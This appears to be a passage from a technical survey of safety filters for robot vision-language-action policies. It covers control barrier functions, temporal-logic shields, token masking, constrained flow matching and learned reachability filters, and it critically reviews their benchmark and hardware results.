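An error in the obstacle's position can use up the whole margin. If the fitted ellipsoid lies 2 centimetres behind the real surface, the gripper reaches that surface at full speed, just as the filter is about to intervene. With a lower gain of γ = 2, the filter would start to slow the gripper at 10 centimetres, and with the same error the gripper would hit the surface at 4 centimetres per second instead of 20. But the lower gain would also slow the robot near every obstacle it has to reach past.

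Errors of this size are common. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used a similar method of locating obstacles and measured a median error of 20.8 millimetres in the ellipsoid's centre. Such errors are usually less harmful than in the head-on example, because an ellipsoid generally extends beyond the object inside it and many errors point away from the gripper's path. When Agarwal deliberately shifted the ellipsoid by 25 millimetres, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions. At 50 millimetres, it kept 73%.

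### Results on SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They chose 16 tasks and made two versions of each, with an obstacle either close to the target object or farther away in the robot's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with slightly different object positions, for a total of 1,600. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves, but the robot can carry on and still complete its task.

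With the gripper restricted to translation, π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7% of episodes on its own and in 77.9% with AEGIS. Its task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1%. Without AEGIS, obstacles that the robot knocked over often fell onto the target or blocked it. In one scenario, the robot had to pick up a milk carton with an obstacle beside it. π0.5 failed all 50 episodes on its own and succeeded in 74% with AEGIS.

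Even with the filter, the robot can still complete a task unsafely. When the target was a chocolate pudding with an obstacle next to it, the filter raised success from 6% to 92%, but the robot avoided a collision in only 32% of episodes. So in at least 60% of episodes, it completed the task but also moved the obstacle.

On the benchmark's long tasks, success rose less, from 35.8% to 43.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that letting the gripper rotate to fit through narrow gaps could raise success considerably, but they did not test this.

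### The theorem and the remaining collisions

Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents every collision between the gripper and the obstacle, assuming that the vision-language model names the right object, the software filters the points precisely, and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Given these assumptions, the proof is sound because the barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids apart.

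Most of their explanations for the remaining collisions are failures of these assumptions. The vision-language model can pick the wrong obstacle. The detector can draw its box in the wrong place. Aggressive filtering of the points can make the ellipsoid too small. The method discards a fifth of the points by design, and if those points belong to the neck of a bottle, the neck may stick out of the ellipsoid. The robot can also hit something with a part of the arm that has no ellipsoid, which the theorem doesn't cover.

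In the plotted runs, h stayed above zero throughout. This confirms that the quadratic program kept its two ellipsoids apart, but not that the ellipsoids matched the objects. A robot could hit an unlisted glass with its forearm while h stayed well above zero.

Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to perception and modelling rather than to the control logic. Later experiments suggest that many would still happen with better perception alone. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran AEGIS with the correct obstacle name supplied by the simulator, and 27% of episodes still had a collision. Agarwal supplied the hazard's exact shape and position to a filter that protected only the gripper. Collisions still occurred in 21.9% of episodes, and extending the protection to the wrist and forearm reduced this to 14.4%.

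Some of the rest may occur because the running system differs from the one assumed in the proof, for example by holding commands constant between control steps. The measure also counts mild events, because the benchmark's threshold is 1 millimetre of movement. Using that threshold, Agarwal found that fewer than half of the filtered robot's recorded collisions with moving hazards involved contact between the robot and the hazard. In some of the others, the robot may have pushed one object into another.

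### Corrections that put the policy in unfamiliar places

Hu and colleagues noticed that the robot sometimes avoided the obstacle but then failed the task. The filter had moved the gripper higher or farther to one side than it had been in the demonstrations, so the next camera image came from an unfamiliar position. The filter had thus caused a distribution shift, and the policy could respond with erratic actions that never brought the arm back toward the goal.

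In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion policy on three simulated tasks while a sphere moved across the table. The policy completed 91% of runs without a safety mechanism and 4% with a CBF filter. They proposed braking along the path the policy has already chosen. Their method turns an action chunk into a trajectory and checks, up to 1,000 times a second, whether the robot can still stop on that trajectory before anything could reach it. With this method, average success was 69% when the rules forbade contact with a moving robot and 72% when they allowed gentle contact.

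Braking keeps the arm in positions similar to those in the policy's training data, and because the policy receives no velocity readings, slowing down doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs. The sphere in the simulation eventually moved out of the way, but if a bottle stood between the gripper and the cup, a robot allowed only to slow down along its chosen path would wait indefinitely.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the CBF filter but changes the demonstrations used for training. In the "diverse" demonstrations, no obstacle is in the path, but the person guiding the robot takes curved routes or veers left or right. In the "multimodal" demonstrations, an obstacle blocks the direct route and the person goes over it or around either side. The policy is trained on both kinds of data before deployment, and the filter acts only while the robot is working.

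The experiments used a real Franka arm. In every run, it had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations of the task and 150 more of the type under test. The results below are the share of 20 runs that π0.5 completed without a collision.

| Training data and filter | Sponge | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% |
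| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% |
| Diverse, with filter | 65% | 75% |
| Multimodal, with filter | 75% | 90% |

In the second row, the unfiltered policy hit the obstacle in every run but still put the sponge in the basket in 30% of them. Adding the filter alone prevented all the collisions but left the robot with only one success in 20. Another VLA, GR00T N1.5, did better, with a 40% success rate on each task after ordinary training and filtering. It also improved with the new data, to between 70% and 90%.

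Every policy had the same number of demonstrations, so the number does not explain the gain. Success on the sponge task also rose as the demonstrations included more ways around the obstacle. The sponge demonstrations helped with the drawer task too. A policy trained on 100 multimodal sponge demonstrations and 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

Huang and colleagues support the method with a short proof. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, p_new the distribution in the added ones, and p_S the distribution that the robot meets when the filter is active. If β is the share of added demonstrations, the triangle inequality gives

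TV(p_mix, p_S) ≤ (1−β)·TV(p₀, p_S) + β·TV(p_new, p_S)

where TV is the total variation distance between two distributions. If the added demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones are, the mixture must be closer too. The proof does not establish that they are closer, which is the difficult part. It also treats p_S as fixed, although a retrained policy moves differently and so receives different corrections. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proposition is.

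Without the filter, π0.5 trained on diverse demonstrations avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. Multimodal training included demonstrations of avoidance, but the resulting policy avoided collisions less often, in 65% and 35% of runs. With the filter, both policies avoided collisions in every run.

The filter prevented collisions in all 240 runs with familiar obstacles, across both tasks and both VLAs, which is far better than it did on SafeLIBERO. It used the same kind of ellipsoids around the gripper and the obstacle as on SafeLIBERO, but each of these scenes had a single obstacle on the direct path.

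### Protecting the forearm and the object in the gripper

A robot reaching over a glass can clear it with the gripper but knock it over with the forearm. Agarwal extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids, three along the forearm and the others on the wrist and gripper. Each adds one linear constraint to the same quadratic program. The filter must also use the arm's geometry to predict how each link will move when the gripper follows a command. Solving the quadratic program on a laptop processor took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of steps.

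With the same perception and controller, extending the filter to cover the arm as well as the gripper reduced collisions on SafeLIBERO from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes, with no statistically significant effect on task success. Compared with the unfiltered policy, however, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Many episodes that would have ended in a collision instead ended with the task unfinished, which is preferable when the obstacle is a glass of water or a person's arm.

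Wilkinson and colleagues dispense with ellipsoids and with choosing a single obstacle. Their filter, VLPSA, divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones from depth measurements, and computes one function h for the whole scene by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

with f negative throughout the free space and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface. The same equation gives the steady temperature of a room that is heated everywhere while its walls stay at zero degrees. The temperature is positive in the open and falls smoothly to zero at every wall, whatever the walls' shape. A function of this kind suits a CBF, which needs a gradient at every point. Ordinary distance lacks one wherever two obstacles are equally near.

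A computer cannot check every point on the arm's surface, but *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite sample is enough. The method chooses points so that every part of the surface lies within a distance ε of one of them, and enlarges all the obstacles by ε. If a sample point stays out of an enlarged obstacle, it is at least ε from the real one, so the patch of surface around the point cannot touch the obstacle. The guarantee covers the whole arm, provided the map contains every obstacle in full and the joints closely follow the commanded velocities.

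A held object changes the robot's shape, so after a grasp VLPSA adds sample points on a box around the object and applies the same constraints to them. On SafeLIBERO, the filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes with these points and 76.7% without them.

The table compares three tests of π0.5 with AEGIS on this benchmark. It gives the percentage of episodes without a collision.

| Test | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS | With the newer filter |
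|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, translation only | 18.7 | 77.9 | – |
| Agarwal | 16.6 | 69.3 | 73.0 (five ellipsoids) |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 (VLPSA) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Wilkinson and colleagues let the gripper rotate, ran the controllers at 100 Hz, gave AEGIS the name of the obstacle, and did not count contacts in which the visible objects never touched. AEGIS still avoided collisions in 69% to 78% of episodes in each of the three tests, so the filter's benefit does not depend on one laboratory's setup.

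VLPSA's extra protection did not produce more safe successes. The robot completed the task without a collision in 52.1% of episodes with VLPSA and 54.4% with AEGIS, a difference within the margin of error. Including episodes with collisions, it completed the task in 55.5% with VLPSA and 68.1% with AEGIS. On the tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA reduced success from 49.5% for the unfiltered policy to 39.0%. Typically, the filter deflected the arm, and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. VLPSA did much better on the long tasks, where safe success rose from 13.2% to 50.2%.

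A filter that protects every object still needs to know which ones the robot may touch. In their hardware experiments, Wilkinson and colleagues used a detector to find the banana and the bowl named in the task, and removed both from the map of obstacles. A wrong detection would remove a real obstacle from the map, so VLPSA still depends on recognizing objects, but the rest of the table would stay protected. If AEGIS chose the wrong object as the obstacle, the real obstacle would have no protection.

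### When the hazard moves

AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once, at the start of the task. If someone then slides the bottle across the table, the filter still keeps the robot away from the bottle's old position. For a moving obstacle, dh/dt needs another term for the change in h caused by the obstacle's motion.

This term limits what any such filter can guarantee. Suppose a hand approaches the gripper at 0.5 metres per second and the gripper, as in the earlier example, can move at no more than 0.2. The condition becomes −0.2u − 0.5 ≥ −10h. Once the hand is within 5 centimetres, only a retreat satisfies it, and within 3 centimetres even full retreat at u = −1 is too slow. No available command then satisfies the inequality, so h no longer meets the definition of a CBF. The requirement for a protective stop is easier to meet because the robot only has to be still when the person arrives, whereas this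 barrier forbids contact even if the person causes it.

Agarwal tested slower hazards, moving at 5 centimetres per second. The filter follows the hazard by optical flow, which tracks small patches of the image from frame to frame, and shifts the ellipsoid's centre every five control steps without refitting the ellipsoid. Over six conditions, including one with a stationary hazard, collisions fell from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%, and the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. AEGIS, with its fixed ellipsoid, had collisions in 35.7% of episodes.

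Tracking accounts for part of this improvement. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres and stopped, the largest displacement tested, collisions occurred in 30.3% of episodes with a fixed ellipsoid, 22.4% with optical flow tracking, and 18.4% with exact knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion. Rerunning the object detector at intervals was no better than using a fixed ellipsoid, largely because a safeguard against wrong detections also rejected correct ones after the hazard had moved more than 5 centimetres.

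Five control steps last a quarter of a second. A hazard moving at 5 centimetres per second travels 1.25 centimetres in that time, but a hand moving at 50 centimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres, well beyond the filter's 2-centimetre margin. The filter's inequality also has no term for the hazard's velocity. Agarwal describes the reduction in collisions as an empirical result rather than a guarantee.

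A more serious weakness is that when the program is unsolvable, because no command satisfies all five constraints, the software executes the policy's original action. Standing still always satisfies this filter's constraints when every h is at or above zero, so apart from numerical errors the program can fail only when some h is negative. The policy's command is therefore executed unchanged when there is no longer proof that the arm is clear of the hazard. Stopping would be a better default in most cases, and Agarwal lists safe fallback behaviour among the improvements still to make.

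On a small SO-101 arm, with a person carrying the hazard by hand, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The robot completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

VLPSA includes the term for moving obstacles and updates its map much faster. On a Franka FR3 arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, it solved Poisson's equation 40 times a second and filtered commands 150 times a second, while π0.5 supplied new action chunks 10 times a second. To reach this speed, it uses 3-centimetre cells for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cells only around the task. On a desktop graphics card, this reduced the time per solution from 92 milliseconds to about 5.

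The policy for this experiment had learned from 430 demonstrations without obstacles. In one continuous trial, the robot twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. Wilkinson and colleagues give no collision rate for the hardware, so the trial shows that the system can react to people in real time but not how often it fails. They acknowledge that the map lags behind fast obstacles and that the arm may be too slow to avoid them.

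## A shield that restricts which actions the policy can generate

A control barrier function can keep a gripper away from a bottle, but some safety rules depend on what the robot did earlier. For example, a kitchen robot that has handled raw chicken must not touch the salad until it has washed its gripper. No function of the current distances can express this rule, because the distances can be the same whether or not the gripper is contaminated. A shield can enforce the rule because engineers derive the shield from a specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

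*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build shields for programs that learn by trial and error. Building a shield requires no access to the policy's internals, so the method also works for a policy that has finished training.

### From a rule to a game

An algorithm first translates the specification into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the parts of the past that the rule depends on. The chicken rule needs three states: clean, contaminated and violated. The engineer supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model of the environment that lists what could happen after each action. The abstraction must include every outcome possible in the real environment, but it doesn't need their probabilities.

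The algorithm then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the rule is ever violated. The winning region is the set of game states from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. It is the discrete counterpart of a safe set in control theory. The shield permits only actions that keep the game inside this region.

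Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, at most 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A check covering only the next second would still allow opening it at 97 litres. The game for this example has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

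### A step with no way back

Suppose a mobile robot is in a corridor one cell wide, with cells numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cell 5 is a dead end, and cell 3 has a side bay. In each round, a delivery cart stays or moves one cell to the right, and then the robot stays or moves one cell. They collide if they share a cell. The cart is now in cell 1, and the robot is in cell 3 and about to move.

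Moving to cell 4 can lead to a collision, even though the cart cannot reach that cell in the next round. Once the robot is there, the cart may advance to cell 2. If the robot then returns to cell 3, the cart can hit it on the next move. Staying in cell 4 or retreating to cell 5 only postpones the collision, because the cart can keep advancing until the robot has nowhere to go.

The algorithm finds this by working backwards. A position (c, r) gives the cells of the cart and the robot when the robot is about to move. In (4, 5), every robot move can lead to an immediate collision, so the algorithm marks that position as lost. It then repeatedly marks any position in which every robot move can lead to either a collision or a marked position. This adds (3, 4) and (3, 5), then (2, 4) and (2, 5), and finally (1, 5). Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 would let the cart bring about the lost position (2,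 4), so the shield forbids it. The robot may wait one more round or enter the bay.

The shield forbids the move even if carts usually stop for robots. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this caution is unavoidable given the abstraction, because for every forbidden action, some environment consistent with the abstraction could make that action lead to a violation.

### Offering choices or correcting them

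A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both use the same winning region and give the same guarantee, but they differ in how closely they follow the policy's ranking of actions. With a preemptive shield, the policy picks its highest-ranked allowed action. A post-posed shield that receives only one proposal has to substitute an allowed action without information about how the policy ranks the alternatives. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the policy submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action.

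The experiments tested shields in grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and an Atari submarine game. The shielded programs never broke the specified rules, and most learned faster than the unshielded ones. For a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, computing the shield took 0.6 seconds.

### Masking the tokens of a navigation policy

A policy that assigns a probability to every possible action also ranks those actions. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) uses this ranking to restrict the actions of three large pretrained policies, SPOC, PoliFormer and Flare, which steer a robot through simulated homes in response to instructions such as "find a mug". At each step, these policies choose from a short list of movements, such as a step forward or a turn. They output each movement as a single token, so a filter can predict the token's effect.

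SafeDec uses signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measured quantities over time, to express its rules. The basic statements are inequalities, such as d(t) − 0.5 > 0 for a robot whose distance d(t) from a stove must stay above half a metre. The operators G (always), F (eventually) and U (until) specify when these inequalities must hold, and can be limited to a time window.

Every STL formula has a robustness score, which measures by how much the robot satisfies or violates it. For "always", the score is the smallest margin over the period. Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the stove. If it passes at distances of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 metres, the robustness is 0.1. If it comes as close as 0.3 metres, the robustness is −0.2. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

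SafeDec uses a unicycle model to predict what a token will do. The model tracks only the robot's position and heading. A forward token moves the robot about 0.2 metres, and a turn token rotates it by about 30 degrees. SafeDec adds the predicted position to the path so far and evaluates the formula, which takes about 10 microseconds per step. A separate localization system has to supply the robot's current position.

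In the hard version, SafeDec sets the score of every violating token to minus infinity before the policy converts scores into probabilities, so the policy can never choose that token. The soft version changes each token's score z to

z + β·e^(αr)

where r is the robustness after the token, and α and β control the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the policy gives a forward step a probability of 67%, a left turn 24% and a right turn 9%, and the forward step would break the rule. Hard masking leaves 73% for the left turn and 27% for the right. With α = 10, β = 1, a robustness of −0.1 for the forward step and 0.1 for either turn, the soft version gives 16%, 61% and 23%.

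The soft version never lowers a token's score but raises the scores of safer tokens more, so the policy can still take an unsafe step if it originally scored that step much higher than the safe ones. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because the dynamics model may wrongly classify a safe action as unsafe, and the soft version leaves that action available.

The table gives averages over the three policies, each run for 200 episodes per rule. The first number is the percentage of episodes in which the robot followed the rule, and the second is the percentage in which it completed the task. The fixed fallback replaces any unsafe choice with a preset action, such as turning on the spot.

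| Method | Avoid marked regions | Visit one region before another | Never re-enter a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75 / 82 | 73 / 81 | 83 / 80 |
| Fixed fallback | 100 / 75 | 100 / 69 | 100 / 70 |
| Hard masking | 100 / 77 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 72 |
| Soft reweighting | 88 / 81 | 92 / 78 | 95 / 77 |

Hard masking's task completion rate was only 2 to 3 percentage points higher than the fixed fallback's, but it was higher for every policy and every rule. Soft reweighting preserved more of the policies' success but was considerably less safe. With it, Flare still entered a forbidden region in 17% of episodes, compared with 24.5% without a filter.

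Kapoor and colleagues also added SafeDec to SafeVLA, a policy already trained to avoid hazards. Hard masking reduced its average safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015, which means the mask prevented violations that safety training had not. Task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. With Flare, the same mask reduced the safety cost only from 0.192 to 0.115. Either the formulas missed some of what the benchmark penalizes or the predicted movements were wrong.

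### When one step of foresight is enough

SafeDec satisfied every rule in the hard-masking tests without solving a game. It checks only whether the path up to the candidate action breaks the rule. This was enough because the regions did not move and the robot could always turn on the spot. A robot outside a forbidden region could therefore stay outside, so every state that satisfied the rule was also in the game's winning region.

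This equivalence does not hold in the delivery cart example. A one-step check would let the robot enter cell 4, and three rounds later the mask could remove every token. A shield computed from the full game cannot run out of actions this way, because every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action. An arm reaching into a cupboard while someone closes the door resembles the cart example more than the static regions.

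Solving the full game for an arm is rarely possible, though. If each of seven joint angles has 100 possible values, the arm alone has 10¹⁴ positions, before the abstraction includes objects or people.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, examine another kind of dead end, in which the robot may harm nothing but can no longer finish its task safely. In the simplest case of their derivation, the ideal probability of the next action a is proportional to

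π(a)·Z(a)

where π(a) is the policy's own probability and Z(a) is the chance that the policy, left to continue, will complete the task safely after a. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take either of two doors, and its chance of completing the task safely is 90% after the left door and 10% after the right. The ideal rule takes the left door 90% of the time. Masking still takes it only half the time, because both steps are safe in themselves.

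This also affects Kapoor and colleagues' goal for SafeDec, which is to sample from the policy's distribution over whole action sequences, restricted to those that obey the rule. Masking one token at a time does not reproduce that distribution. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) treats the problem as an optimization and derives the smallest change to the action distribution that achieves a chosen level of STL satisfaction.

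Nguyen and colleagues adapted the soft version of SafeDec to six combinations of task and policy. It lowered the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Episodes also became shorter, so part of the reduction in safety cost may have come from robots stopping early. Nguyen and colleagues' own method steps in mainly when the policy repeats an action that has just failed or caused a collision. It lowered the safety cost by 2% to 58% and never reduced success by more than 2.5 points. It relies on safety costs from the simulator and estimates future prospects from recent history without computing Z.

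They also tried estimating Z directly by simulating four continuations for each of up to three actions at one early decision. Safe completions rose from 48 to 52 out of 172 episodes, which is too small a difference to show that the look-ahead helped.

### Why masking does not transfer to action chunks

SafeDec depends on each token being a complete movement. The first of OpenVLA's seven tokens fixes only one of the action's seven numbers, and whether the gripper will hit a glass depends on the others. A filter could safely remove that token only after checking that no choice of the remaining six would avoid the glass. FAST tokens are even harder to check, because the filter has no positions to test until it decompresses the whole chunk.

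Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 have no list of actions to mask, but a filter could generate complete chunks until one is safe. *CS-Pi* (2026) points out that every chunk accepted this way is plausible under the policy, but the wait becomes impractical when safe chunks are rare. If 1 chunk in 20 is safe and each takes 76 milliseconds, as in the π0.5 timings, the robot would wait about 1.5 seconds on average unless the computer generated several in parallel. A filter could instead move an unsafe chunk to the nearest safe one, but the policy might almost never produce the resulting motion. *CS-Pi* resamples from a reduced noise level, so the policy still helps generate the corrected chunk.

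### Barrier constraints inside the flow

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct π0.5's chunk while the policy is still generating it. After each of the 10 denoising steps, their method adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's next 10 positions. It then computes B_j, the gap between gripper and obstacle at position j minus a margin of 1 centimetre, and requires

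B_j ≥ (1 − γ)·B_(j−1)

This is the barrier condition for discrete steps. If the chunk violates the condition, a solver finds the smallest change to the velocities that satisfies it at all 10 positions. This takes less than a millisecond. The next denoising step starts from the corrected chunk, so the policy can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour.

Setting γ to 0.9 lets the gap shrink by up to 90% in a single step, so the condition itself is a weak restriction. The early warning comes from checking 10 positions. At the speed and control rate of the AEGIS experiments, the gripper could travel 10 centimetres in the time those positions span, whereas AEGIS made its first correction 2 centimetres from the obstacle.

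On SafeLIBERO, the robot with the shield avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes, compared with 77.9% for AEGIS, and completed the task in 81.6%, compared with 68.1%. The gain was largest on the long tasks, where success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. English and colleagues attribute this to the policy being able to adapt, whereas corrections made after it generates an action push the robot further from its training data each time it passes an obstacle.

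The explanation is plausible, but the comparison favours the new method in two ways. English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in camera images. Their runs also appear to have had a higher step limit. On one version of an object task, the unfiltered policy failed every episode and averaged exactly 300 steps, which suggests a limit of 300. On the other version, the new method averaged 484. A higher limit would raise task success regardless of the filter.

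The method protects only the gripper, and it measures the gap along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle. This can overstate the true gap, whereas the plane in AEGIS can only understate it. On one object task, the method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that their approximation allowed too little clearance.

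Early in the process the chunk is mostly noise, and the positions it implies mean little. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore begins with a loose constraint and tightens it as the noise decreases. Most of the correction happens early, when it disturbs the learned motion least. The paper proves that the finished sample satisfies the constraint, and every sample did in its tests, which included robot manipulation policies. As with AEGIS, the proof does not cover errors in perception.

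### When the abstraction or the labels are wrong

A shield's proof holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If a faulty valve let 3 litres per second into the water tank, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and cause an overflow, even though the shield permitted it.

The original construction also stops protecting the system once an observation shows that the shield's model of the environment is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues count any play in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win for the system, because no strategy could be responsible for behaviour outside the model. After such a departure, every action counts as winning, so the shield permits all of them. A safer design would treat the departure as an alarm and hand control to a fallback such as a protective stop.

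Small errors in the dynamics can have little effect. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step to the robot's motion, the robot followed the rules only slightly less often. SafeDec starts each prediction from the robot's current position, which probably stops the errors from building up.

A filter can use robustness scores to allow for errors of known size. Taking the minimum or maximum of several distances cannot amplify an error, so if every distance is accurate to 3 centimetres, the robustness is too. Requiring a measured robustness above 3 centimetres therefore still guarantees that the rule holds. But a margin cannot compensate for a stove that the detector missed.

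Rules with memory are especially vulnerable to missed detections. If the camera fails to recognize raw chicken during the few seconds the robot handles it, the automaton remains in its "clean" state, and the shield will let the robot touch the salad minutes later. A distance-based filter can recover as soon as the detector finds the obstacle again, but the automaton gets no later evidence of the contamination unless another sensor provides it.

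Someone also has to write the rules, and Kapoor and colleagues assume that roboticists will do this in terms of measurable positions. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses vision-language models to turn written instructions into STL specifications, then enforces and monitors them while the robot works. Across 49 combinations of manipulation task and constraint, the robot completed the task without breaking the constraint 80% of the time. On real tabletop tasks, the specifications raised the rate of safe success by up to 45 percentage points over a similar system without them. A person can read a specification and correct a mistranslated rule before the robot moves, which is not possible when the rule exists only in a policy's weights.

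## A safety filter learned inside a world model

A robot that lifts an open bag of candy by its closed end will spill it, but nobody has a formula for when the spill becomes unavoidable. Barrier functions need a distance and shields need a written rule, and both are hard to supply for a soft bag whose contents are hidden. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter trained on recordings of a robot handling such a bag. This Latent Safety Filter predicts the result of each proposed action and overrides the policy if the result would leave no way to avoid a spill.

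The predictions come from a dynamics model that the developers trained for the filter. This model is separate from the policy and contains no information about what the policy expects to happen. The filter needs the camera images, the arm's position and the proposed action, but nothing from inside the policy.

### A world model and a failure classifier

A world model is trained to predict the next observation, or a compressed version of it, from the current one and an action. An encoder computes the compressed version, called the latent state z, from the camera images, and a transition model predicts the next z.

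For the candy task, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used a world model called DINO-WM. Its encoder, DINOv2, is a pretrained vision network that describes an image as 256 patches with 384 numbers each. The transition model learns to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from the last three latent states, arm positions and actions. The training data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of picking up the bag without spilling, and 150 of picking it up and spilling. The data had to include spills because a world model cannot reliably predict an outcome missing from its data.

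The team then hand-labelled the frames in which candy had fallen out and trained a small network ℓ to classify latent states. Its score ℓ(z) is positive for safe states and negative for failures. This classifier detects a spill only once candy is on the table, so the filter also has to compute which earlier states lead to a spill.

### The safety Bellman equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. It assigns each state a value V that satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

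V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

- z is the current latent state.
- ℓ(z) is the classifier's score for that state.
- a is an action the robot could take, and max_a selects the safest one.
- z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after a. If the model's predictions are random, the equation uses the average of V(z′).
- V(z) is the lowest score the robot will ever reach from z if it always takes the safest action.

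Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later successes can compensate for a failure. Here the value is a minimum over time, so it reflects the worst moment. A negative V(z) means failure is unavoidable, even if ℓ(z) is still positive.

Consider a bag with three possible states:

| State | ℓ | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | Holding still keeps it level; a sharp pull tips it |
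| Tipping | 0.6 | Every action leads to a spill |
| Spilled | −1 | It stays spilled |

The spilled state has V = −1. For the tipping bag, V = min{0.6, −1} = −1, although no candy has fallen yet. For the level bag, the state stays the same if the robot holds still, so V = min{1, max{V, −1}}. Any number from −1 to 1 solves this equation. The correct value is 1, because the robot can hold the bag level indefinitely.

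To obtain a unique solution, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1−γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

With γ = 0.95, the spilled state still has V = −1 and the level state has V = 1. The tipping state has V = 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.95 = −0.92.

Discounting gives distant failures less weight. If the candy took 20 steps to fall out, with ℓ = 0.6 until then, the value at the start would be about 0.03, which is slightly positive even though the spill is inevitable. At 15 steps per second, that spill is only 1.3 seconds away. Setting γ closer to 1 reduces the problem, as does intervening at a threshold above zero.

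Engineers can solve the equation exactly on a grid for a system with a few state variables, but the latent state in the candy task has almost 100,000 numbers. The team therefore used reinforcement learning to train one network to estimate V and another to choose the safest action. Both were trained on sequences generated by the world model, so training required no real spills and no demonstrations of recovery.

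During operation, the world model predicts the latent state z′ that would follow the policy's proposed action. The robot executes that action if V(z′) is above 0.3 and the safety network's action otherwise. In the three-state example, this rule blocks the sharp pull while the bag is still level, because the predicted next state has a value of −0.92. The classifier alone would give the tipping bag 0.6 and allow the pull.

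### Tests with a car, blocks and candy

The first test used a simulated car with an obstacle, for which the exact safe set is known. The filter worked from images and correctly classified 97.6% of states, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that had the car's true position and heading. Its safety network avoided a collision from 240 of 250 difficult but safe starting states, compared with 246 for the other filter. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error made the filter more cautious, but missing data can also make a filter overconfident.

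In the second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over, though it could touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't raise an alarm until step 28, when they had fallen.

Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80%. A competing method that estimated the risk of failure reduced falls to 22% at its stricter setting, but the robot completed the task in only 8% of runs. In this simulation, though not on the real robot, the policy had learned with the same world model that the filter used, so the two could share its errors.

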